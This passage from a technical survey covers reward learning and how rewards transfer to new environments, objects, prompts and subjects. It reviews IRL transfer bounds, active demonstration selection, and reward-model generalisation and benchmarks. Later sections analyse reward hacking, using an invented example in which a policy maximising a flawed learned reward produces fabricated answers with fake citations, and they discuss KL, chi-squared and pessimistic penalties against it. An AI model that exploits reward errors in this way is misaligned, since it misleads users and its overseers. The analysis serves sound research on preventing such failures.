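where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the two environments and $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards that the method considers. If the dynamics barely change, the largest angle is small and the reward transfers. More demonstrations reduce only the first term, so beyond some point they no longer improve the guarantee for a very different environment.

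The theorems describe how transfer depends on variety, but the bounds are far too loose to use. With Shannon entropy, the usual measure of randomness, the bound for two experts includes the factors $|\mathcal{A}|^{2+H}$ and $\exp(2RH/\tau)$. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $H$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ sets how randomly the experts act. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = \tau = 1$, these two factors multiply to about 2 trillion. The bound also gets looser as the experts become more consistent, because an expert who almost never takes a second-best action reveals little about how much worse that action is.

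Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra step. They learned a reward from two experts, one acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind, then tested it with a south wind, and with no wind but the controls switched around. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different and improved transfer, consistent with the theorem. The experiments used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations, which would be a lot for a human expert to provide for such a small task.

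### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If demonstrations are expensive and changing the environment is cheap, a developer can look for the environments that reveal the most. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, for example, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for choosing from a fixed list of environments:

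1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn until there are enough for a rough estimate of the reward.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best policy there would respond to small changes in the estimated reward. A strong response means that behaviour in that environment gives a lot of information about that part of the reward.
3. Compare this with the information already collected, and ask for the next demonstrations where the gain is largest.
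4. Estimate the reward again from all the demonstrations and return to step 2.

Suppose that past demonstrations contain 50 units of information about the value of one goal and 2 units about another. An environment that offers 5 more units about the first goal has a relative gain of 5/50, or 0.1. One that offers a single unit about the second has a gain of 1/2, or 0.5, so the method chooses it. With several uncertain parts of the reward, matrices replace these numbers. Let $\mathcal{H}_P$ be the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the reward's parameters, and $\mathcal{H}_k$ the sum of these matrices over the first $k$ rounds. The gain from an environment $P$ is then

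$$g_k(P) = \big\|\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal{H}_P\,\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\big\|,$$

with a generalised inverse if some parts of the reward cannot affect behaviour in any available environment.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $d_U$ is the number of dimensions of the reward that the environments on the list can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related measure that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the limit. The length of the list does not appear, although a longer list makes the first phase longer. If the method simply took each environment in turn, the guarantee would get worse in proportion to the length of the list, because most demonstrations might come from environments that reveal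 nothing new.

For an environment outside the list, the limit has a second term, which covers the parts of the reward that matter in that environment but do not affect behaviour in any listed one. Only a better list, not more data, can reduce this term. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert's degree of randomness is known, and that the first phase takes up no more than half of the rounds.

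### Tests of active selection

Villin and colleagues saw the largest reduction in demonstrations on a set of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. When the method chose mazes actively, it reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. Their claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. But the result is for a version that skips the first phase, and the guarantee does not cover that version. The full method used a third of its demonstrations on the first phase and matched that version only after about 60 demonstrations.

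The active rule often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the non-goal squares all had the same reward. So a demonstration can be informative even if the expert cannot complete the task.

In another experiment, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations from a list of ten random environments and tested the result on 1,000 unseen ones. They used two kinds of list. In the first, all ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the second, some were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst-case loss multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

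| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Full two-phase method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With the evenly varied list, most of the improvement came from having several environments, and actively choosing among them added little. Active selection helped more with the uneven list, where cycling through the environments wasted demonstrations on similar ones.

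The last two rows go against the usual argument for IRL, that a learned reward transfers better than copied behaviour. With demonstrations from only one environment, a policy trained on the learned reward did worse in unseen environments than a direct copy of the expert's behaviour. The reward in these tests could depend on actions, so one environment left much of it undetermined. Inferring a reward was better than copying here only when the demonstrations were varied.

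All of these tests used small environments with at most 49 states, where a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems, including rewards represented by neural networks, to future work.

### New objects

A reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the agent meets something that was not in the demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag. A reward for packing paintbrushes and a reward for packing art supplies both fit the demonstration, but only the second is useful when the table holds modelling clay. Varying the dynamics would not help choose between them.

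Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to make this choice. Their method leaves the learned reward $R$ unchanged and translates the new scene into the old one:

1. Give the language model the person's demonstrations, along with other trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. Ask it what intention explains the difference. It might answer "pack art supplies".
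2. In a new scene, ask the language model which objects matter for that intention. Replace each of these with the training object that had the same role, and treat the rest as distractions.
3. Apply the old reward to the translated trajectory.

The reward of a new trajectory $\xi$ is $R(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi))$, where $\hat\omega$ is the inferred intention and $f_{\hat\omega}$ is the translation. The clay takes the place of the paintbrush and earns the same reward. Matching objects by appearance would instead replace the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and matching them by name would replace it with a toothbrush.

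Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated robot-arm tasks with more than 50 objects, and none of the test objects appeared in training. The first two tasks were carrying a mug without passing over water-sensitive objects and sweeping paper items away from a spill. The other two were packing a bag and filling a drawer, each with two possible intentions. The researchers measured how often the translated reward was higher for the correct one of two trajectories. GIFT improved on the next best method by 7% on the first two tasks and 20% on the other two. The comparison included a language model that translated objects without first inferring an intention, so general knowledge about objects does not account for the whole gain.

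In a smaller test, GIFT inferred intentions from demonstrations with a physical arm. Its rewards then favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

The demonstrations still do not determine the intention. Packing a paintbrush is also consistent with "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. GIFT transfers well when the language model infers the intention the person had, much as CLIP does well on drawings because its pretraining data contained drawings. Amin and colleagues warn that the language model may infer an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and GIFT cannot signal when it is uncertain. In their experiments, they also gave GIFT correct written descriptions of the objects, which a robot would have to produce from its camera images.

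### New tasks seen through a camera

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that takes two camera views of the scene and a written description of the task, and produces a single score. Frozen pretrained networks turn the images and text into features, and only a small network on top of them is trained.

This is not IRL in the usual sense, because the training data come with known rewards from a simulator. Krack and colleagues object that a reward learned only from successful demonstrations is undefined in situations that the expert never gets into, which are exactly the ones a new policy meets first. They therefore recorded both expert and random behaviour on 24 simulated tasks. For two states from the same task, the model learns to give the higher score to the state with the higher true reward. If $\Delta s$ is the first score minus the second, and $y$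 is $+1$ when the first state is better and $-1$ when the second is, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-y\,\Delta s/\tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss falls once the order is right. Models trained on human comparisons, the subject of the next section, use a similar loss.

Rewording the task description reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs by only 0.002. The share fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing, in a harder test where the task was closing a drawer and the training tasks had included opening a drawer but not closing one. Krack and colleagues attribute much of this fall to the test itself, because the simulator's reward for closing the drawer is almost always zero during random behaviour, while their model's scores vary continuously.

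The model did better on expert runs alone, where Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one, fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Ignoring ties, it still ordered about 86% of pairs correctly. But progress is easiest to recognise when an expert moves steadily towards the goal, and a policy learning from scratch needs guidance long before it can do that. After training in simulation, the model also gave plausible scores on a real robot arm, although there were no true rewards to compare them with.

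When Krack and colleagues used the model to train policies, they kept a simple success signal as the reward and used the model's score only as the potential $\Phi$ in the shaping formula. Since this shaping uses the actual next state, a mistaken score may slow learning but should not change which policy is best. The guarantee is only approximate here, because it requires the score to depend on the full state, and a camera may not show everything that matters.

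Policies could learn most of the eight tasks in this experiment with the model's scores or the simulator's detailed reward, but not from the success signal alone. No method solved the assembly task. The model had been trained on all eight tasks, so the experiment does not show whether its scores for an unseen task, such as closing the drawer, would be good enough to train a policy.

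## Reward models for language models on new prompts, responses and subjects

Most people would find it hard to write an ideal response to every request a language model might get, but they can usually tell which of two responses is better. Developers therefore tend to use comparisons instead of demonstrations to train a reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training comparisons include only some of the prompts, writing styles and subjects that the reward model will later be used on.

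### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that somebody preferred and a response $y^-$ that they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into the probability of that choice:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives an 82% chance that a person prefers the first. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.20 if the person preferred the first response and 1.70 if they preferred the second.

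Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt affect the loss, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. The comparisons also don't show why people preferred a response. If the preferred response in most pairs is both more accurate and longer, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the comparisons about equally well, but the two rewards rank the responses differently when the more accurate one is shorter.

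The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

### Explicit, implicit and generative models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare ways of computing the score. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer to a language model. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, and the new layer multiplies these by a list of weights $u$:

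$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

An implicit reward model has no scoring layer. Its score depends on how much training has changed the probability of a response, from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ in the original language model to $\pi(y\mid x)$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose probability has tripled gets a reward of 0.11. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, so the network it trains is both the policy and the reward model.

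A generative reward model writes a judgement. It may give its reasons and then name the better of two responses. In a simpler version, the model answers whether a response is good, and the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" is the score.

### Separating the three shifts

Suppose developers train a reward model on chat responses that all came from one language model. Later, users may send new kinds of prompts, a different language model may write the responses, or the subject may change from chat to code.

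In 2023, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues measured the effects of changing prompts and responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a small reward model on comparisons of summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarise. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy.

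| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Accuracy was lowest when both were in the same foreign language, so a mismatch between the languages does not explain the loss.

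LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. Again, changes to the responses harmed performance more than changes to the prompts. With moderate changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence fell as well, although it was unclear whether the original preferences still applied.

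Even completely random prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This is worrying because nobody can tell if a summary is faithful without reading the original text. The model probably relied largely on how well the summaries were written.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts, and its results suggest a similar tendency. The models did very well on extreme shifts, partly because they favoured low-perplexity responses, which are those a language model rates as probable. This preference led to wrong judgements on examples designed to expose it, including some where the prompt offered the model $100 or a free personal trainer for answering incorrectly. On 6 of 15 such shifts, even methods that used the models' internal representations did about as well as guessing, or worse.

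Unlike the two studies above, *Divergent Paths* (2026) isolates a change in which model wrote the responses. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, and trains a reward model to predict the outcome of a run. The reward model had an average AUC of 0.795 when it was trained on runs by one language model and tested on runs by another, compared with about 0.86 when its training data included runs by the tested model. Adding runs by a second model to the training data raised the AUC on the unseen model to 0.835, which closed about three fifths of the gap. All the language models had attempted the same tasks, so the gain came from the variety of models and not from new tasks.

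On unseen benchmarks covering new subjects, however, the AUC fell to the level of the untrained network or below, regardless of how many models the training data covered. Training on all the benchmarks together gave about the same results as training on each one separately, so the extra variety did no harm, but it did not produce a reward model that worked on other benchmarks.

### Why implicit models depend on exact words

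Earlier studies found that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones, even with the same language model, data and loss. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how one training step changes the score of an unseen response.

They first assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. In an explicit model, a step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ changes the score of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

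$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = c\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle,$$

where $c$ is a positive number. Suppose the representation is $(1, 0)$ for "yes" and $(-1, 0)$ for "no", and people preferred "yes". The difference between them is $(2, 0)$. If "certainly" has the representation $(0.9, 0.1)$, its score rises by $1.8c$. If "nope" has $(-0.8, 0.2)$, its score falls by $1.6c$. The model ranks the new pair correctly without having seen either word, because words with similar meanings have similar representations.

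In an implicit model, each word has its own output weights, which help set its probability. For one-word responses, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the weights of the two words in the pair. Training on "yes" and "no" leaves the weights of "certainly" and "nope" unchanged, so the difference between their rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting accuracy on unseen words remains 50% throughout training, however good the hidden representations are.

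With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than guess. The effect of a word $b$ in the preferred response on a word $a$ in the new one depends on the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi_b(a) - \pi_a(b) + \sum_v \pi_a(v)\,\pi_b(v),$$

where $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the model's probabilities for the next word at the two positions, and the first term is 1 if the words are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that at both positions the probabilities are 50% for "yes", 30% for "certainly" and 20% for "no". If the preferred response contains "yes", the coefficient is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38$ for another "yes" but $0 - 0.3 - 0.5 + 0.38 = -0.42$ for "certainly". When the two contexts have similar representations, preferring "yes" therefore tends to lower the reward for its synonym. The words in the rejected response have the opposite effect, so the total depends on both.

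An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, because its reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. Raising a correct response's probability from one in a trillion to two in a trillion adds as much reward as raising it from 10% to 20%, even though the model will still almost never write a two-in-a-trillion response. This contradicts a different explanation others had suggested, that an implicit model must learn to do both.

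Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a ten-point network once and returns to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but generated no correct routes.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In their first test of wording, the prompts asked whether the language model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed (e.g. "A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed (e.g. "My judgement: no"). Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%.

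The wording of the paraphrases probably contributed to this reversal. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected originals, so a model that had learned to avoid "My" would rank the paraphrases the wrong way round. Such a model would still be relying on surface words, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

Razin and colleagues then trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons of chat responses or 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions, this time letting the hidden representations change. They started from six language models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase and translate the chat test set, and 39 of 40 paraphrases checked by hand kept the original meaning. The table gives the average accuracy over the six language models and three runs of each. The generative models here answered "Yes" or "No"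 without writing out reasoning.

| Test set | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Chat training: generative | Maths training: explicit | Maths training: implicit | Maths training: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% | 48.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |
| Chat, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 55.2% |
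| Chat, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 54.8% |
| Maths, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Maths, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% | 60.4% | 74.0% | 64.5% |

After chat training, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on all four chat test sets. But paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit ones. The explicit models' lead on reworded chat is therefore no larger than their lead on the original test set. Razin and colleagues attribute the original lead to wording too, since new responses in the same style also use different words from those in training. This explanation is plausible, but these chat results alone do not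 establish it.

The maths results support the theory more clearly. After training on RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit models both reached about 97% on new examples from that dataset. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the shift between the two datasets mainly as a change of wording, but the datasets may also differ in other ways. Oddly, the implicit models scored 22 points higher on the RewardBench maths pairs after training on chat than after training on maths.

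When the subject changed, implicit models often did better than explicit ones. On code, they led by about 8 points after chat training and 14 after maths training. On RewardBench's maths pairs, they led by 22 points after chat training, but on RewardMATH the two kinds scored the same. Razin and colleagues leave explaining these results to future work. No kind of model transferred well from maths to chat, where accuracies ranged from 43% to 55%.

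The general pattern held when they changed the learning rate and $\beta$. It also held when they removed the original model's probabilities from the implicit reward, and when they let the explicit model use the representations of every word in the response. They ran these checks on one language model. Each test set has only 200 examples, so differences of two or three points in the table may be due to chance.

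### Protecting representations and varying the data

If explicit reward models transfer through their hidden representations, developers have a reason to preserve those representations during training. Training on a few thousand comparisons could distort them, as fine-tuning distorted image features in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues. The simplest precaution is to freeze the language model and train only the scoring layer. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which frozen reward models were competitive, but they do not test whether freezing improves transfer.

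Another approach adds a term to the Bradley-Terry loss that discourages the use of irrelevant features. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's representation from the response, and uses the decoder to compute a score for each training pair. The score had almost no correlation with response length, so the added term is not just a penalty on long responses. This lack of correlation does not show that the reward model handles unfamiliar responses better.

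Developers can also vary irrelevant features of the data. For example, they could paraphrase or reformat both responses in a pair and keep the recorded preference, just as recoloured digits keep their labels. The closest evidence is the gain in *Divergent Paths* from adding a second language model, which varied how the agents worked but not their tasks. As with images, such changes can remove something that matters, such as the indentation a Python program needs to run.

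### Reasoning before scoring

In Razin and colleagues' table, generative reward models follow much the same pattern as explicit ones, so producing a word instead of a number apparently makes little difference by itself. A model that reasons before it decides could do better, because it can check a calculation or compare a response with the request.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests this on value models, which predict how well a partly written response will turn out. It compares a version that reasons in writing with one that scores directly, both trained on the same mathematical problems. The reasoning version had a modestly lower squared error on familiar data, and its relative advantage grew as the test problems became less familiar. On a set of harder competition problems, its error was less than half that of the direct scorer. A value model serves a different purpose from a reward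 model, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a survey of the field and their own experiments. Reward models that output a score directly have particular trouble with new subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning formats. On some reasoning tasks, generative reward models typically do better than direct scorers built on the same language model, but they usually take longer to run, which matters when training involves scoring a very large number of responses.

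Results outside the training subjects are still uneven. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a separate generative judge for each of three subjects and then combines their abilities in one model. On ordinary chat, a subject outside its training, the combined model scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the original language model and 58.1% for a judge trained on all three subjects together. On creative writing, the combined model was 5.3 points ahead of the jointly trained judge at picking the best of several responses, but 2.8 points behind at comparing pairs.

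### Benchmarks and the reasons behind a verdict

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference give a reward model many pairs of responses and report its accuracy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) also checks whether generative judges choose the right response for the right reason. In one of its examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the better response is sympathetic and also happens to use bullet points. An ordinary benchmark would mark a judge correct even if it preferred that response because of the bullet points.

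Gemini 3 Pro identified such cases by writing reference reasons for each correct verdict and checking whether a judge's own reasons matched them. In the table, "wrong reasons" is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons did not match.

| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: wrong reasons | RewardBench 2: accuracy | RewardBench 2: wrong reasons | PPE: accuracy | PPE: wrong reasons |
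|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 88.5% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 65.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% | 65.7% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% | 65.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 3.4% | 64.7% | 6.9% |
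| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 92.0% | 1.7% | 62.7% | 1.6% |

The models' accuracies are close, particularly on PPE, where GPT-5 scores slightly below a much smaller open model, but their shares of wrong reasons differ far more. Gemini 3 Pro's figures are probably too favourable, since it wrote the reference reasons and did the grading.

Training Qwen3-14B as a judge on verdicts alone made it slightly more accurate but increased its share of wrong reasons on all three benchmarks. R-Align, a method from Lai and colleagues, rewards the judge in training only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. It reduced the share of wrong reasons on all three benchmarks and was at least as accurate as training on verdicts alone.

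### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can have very different effects when used for training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ by less than one point on each benchmark, and Lai and colleagues used each of them to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

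Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's wrong reasons, which the policy could learn to exploit. The comparison shows that equally accurate judges can lead to different results, but two judges are too few to establish the cause, and a judge's written reasons may not have determined its verdict. Lai and colleagues also report consistent gains for policies trained with R-Align's judges, which further supports their explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of markedly different quality.

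*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares a benchmark's ranking of reward models with their ranking in two uses. One is best-of-N, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The other is training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two other benchmarks of personal preferences had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the comparison had only six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

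Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* why ranking accuracy can be a poor guide. It counts every error equally, but the effect of an error depends on the policy being trained. An error about a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Some errors even help, as in this invented example with three possible responses. In a simplified model, the push that training gives each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward.

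| Response | Probability | True reward | Push with true reward | Mistaken reward | Push with mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1.0 | +0.007 | 1.0 | +0.010 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.5 | +0.120 | 0.0 | −0.005 |
| Bad | 50% | 0.0 | −0.128 | 0.0 | −0.005 |

With the true reward, training at first pushes the mediocre response up 16 times as strongly as the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. The mistaken reward does not distinguish the mediocre response from the bad one, which lowers its ranking accuracy, but training with it makes only the excellent response more likely.

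They therefore adjusted ranking accuracy for how much each error would harm the training of a given policy. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adjusted measures usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. Because the measures depend on the starting policy, the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

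## When training a policy on a learned reward creates the shift

A learned reward can fail even when nothing outside training changes, unlike in the last two sections, where a building's layout or the subject of the prompts changed. Developers fit the reward to comparisons of an existing policy's behaviour, then train a new policy to score as highly as possible on it. This training favours high-scoring behaviour, including behaviour that the reward overrates. If the old policy rarely behaved that way, the comparisons contain few examples that could have corrected the error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure for language models, in which both responses in every comparison come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

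### A reward that is right on 99% of the data

In this invented example, the old policy gives three kinds of response to factual questions.

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an explanation | 49% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, without an explanation | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented, with fake citations | 1% | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The learned reward is exactly right on 99% of the data, and its average error is 0.012. When two responses of different kinds are drawn from the data, the learned reward ranks them correctly 96% of the time. The old policy gets an average true reward of 0.74, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always makes up its answers and gets 0, the lowest possible.

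A simple bound shows what went wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error on the data, and let $C_\pi$ be the largest factor by which a policy $\pi$ makes any response more common than it is in the data. The average error on that policy's own responses is then at most $C_\pi\,\varepsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward and $\pi^*$ is the best under the true one, the regret, which is the true reward lost by using $\hat\pi$, satisfies

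$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi}\big)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here the two factors are about 2 and 100, so the bound is 1.22, and the actual regret is 1. A lower error would not necessarily reduce the regret. If only one response in a million were invented, $\varepsilon$ would be about a millionth, but the same policy would still maximise the learned reward. Low error guarantees low regret only if the data cover everything the new policy might do. If every possible response made up at least 1% of the data, an error of 0.0005 would limit the regret to 0.1. A language model has far too many possible responses for any dataset to meet this condition.

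Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a related result for rewards fitted to comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The error in the estimated weights, measured mainly in the directions the data cover well, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. Yet they construct a four-action problem in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n$ above 1. The estimate for a rarely compared action can stay badly wrong even as the measured error shrinks.

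### Staying close to the old policy

The usual precaution is to penalise the new policy for moving away from the old one, $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's old probability by $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. The table applies this to the example.

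| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence | Share of invented responses | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 13% | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 2.07 | 53% | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| No penalty | 4.61 | 100% | 1.20 | 0.00 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then collapses. A suitable penalty gives a better policy than the old one, but a developer who sees only the learned reward cannot tell where the true reward peaks. The penalty also does not correct the learned reward. If the rare responses had really deserved a reward of 1.2, a penalty weight of 0.2 would still have limited them to 5%.

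Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out when such a penalty guarantees an improvement. They suppose that the learned and true rewards have a correlation $\rho$ above zero on the old policy's behaviour, and they speak of reward hacking when optimising the learned reward leaves the true reward below the old policy's. They recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \sum_y (\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2/\pi_0(y)$, instead of KL. A short calculation shows why this works. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the old policy,

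$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{learned gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The correlation in the example is 0.89. For the policy with $\lambda = 0.2$, $\chi^2$ is 0.82, and the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.14. It rises by 0.17. For the policy without a penalty, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the formula guarantees nothing. Chi-squared increases much faster than KL when a policy does things the old policy almost never did, and the learned reward is least reliable for those things.

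In tasks with many steps, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, not just their choices within each state. They tested this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model, and report higher true reward in every case. The guarantee still depends on $\rho$, which developers have to estimate from data on the old policy.

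### Pessimism about rare behaviour

A pessimistic method lowers the reward of anything it has little evidence about. In the simplest case, which *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes, it subtracts an amount that depends on the number of comparisons $n_a$ involving option $a$:

$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(a) = \hat r(a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_a}}.$$

Suppose that $c$ is 1 and the data contain 490 correct responses with explanations and 10 invented ones. A correct response then scores $1.0 - 0.05 = 0.95$ and an invented one scores $1.2 - 0.32 = 0.88$, so the policy chooses the correct response.

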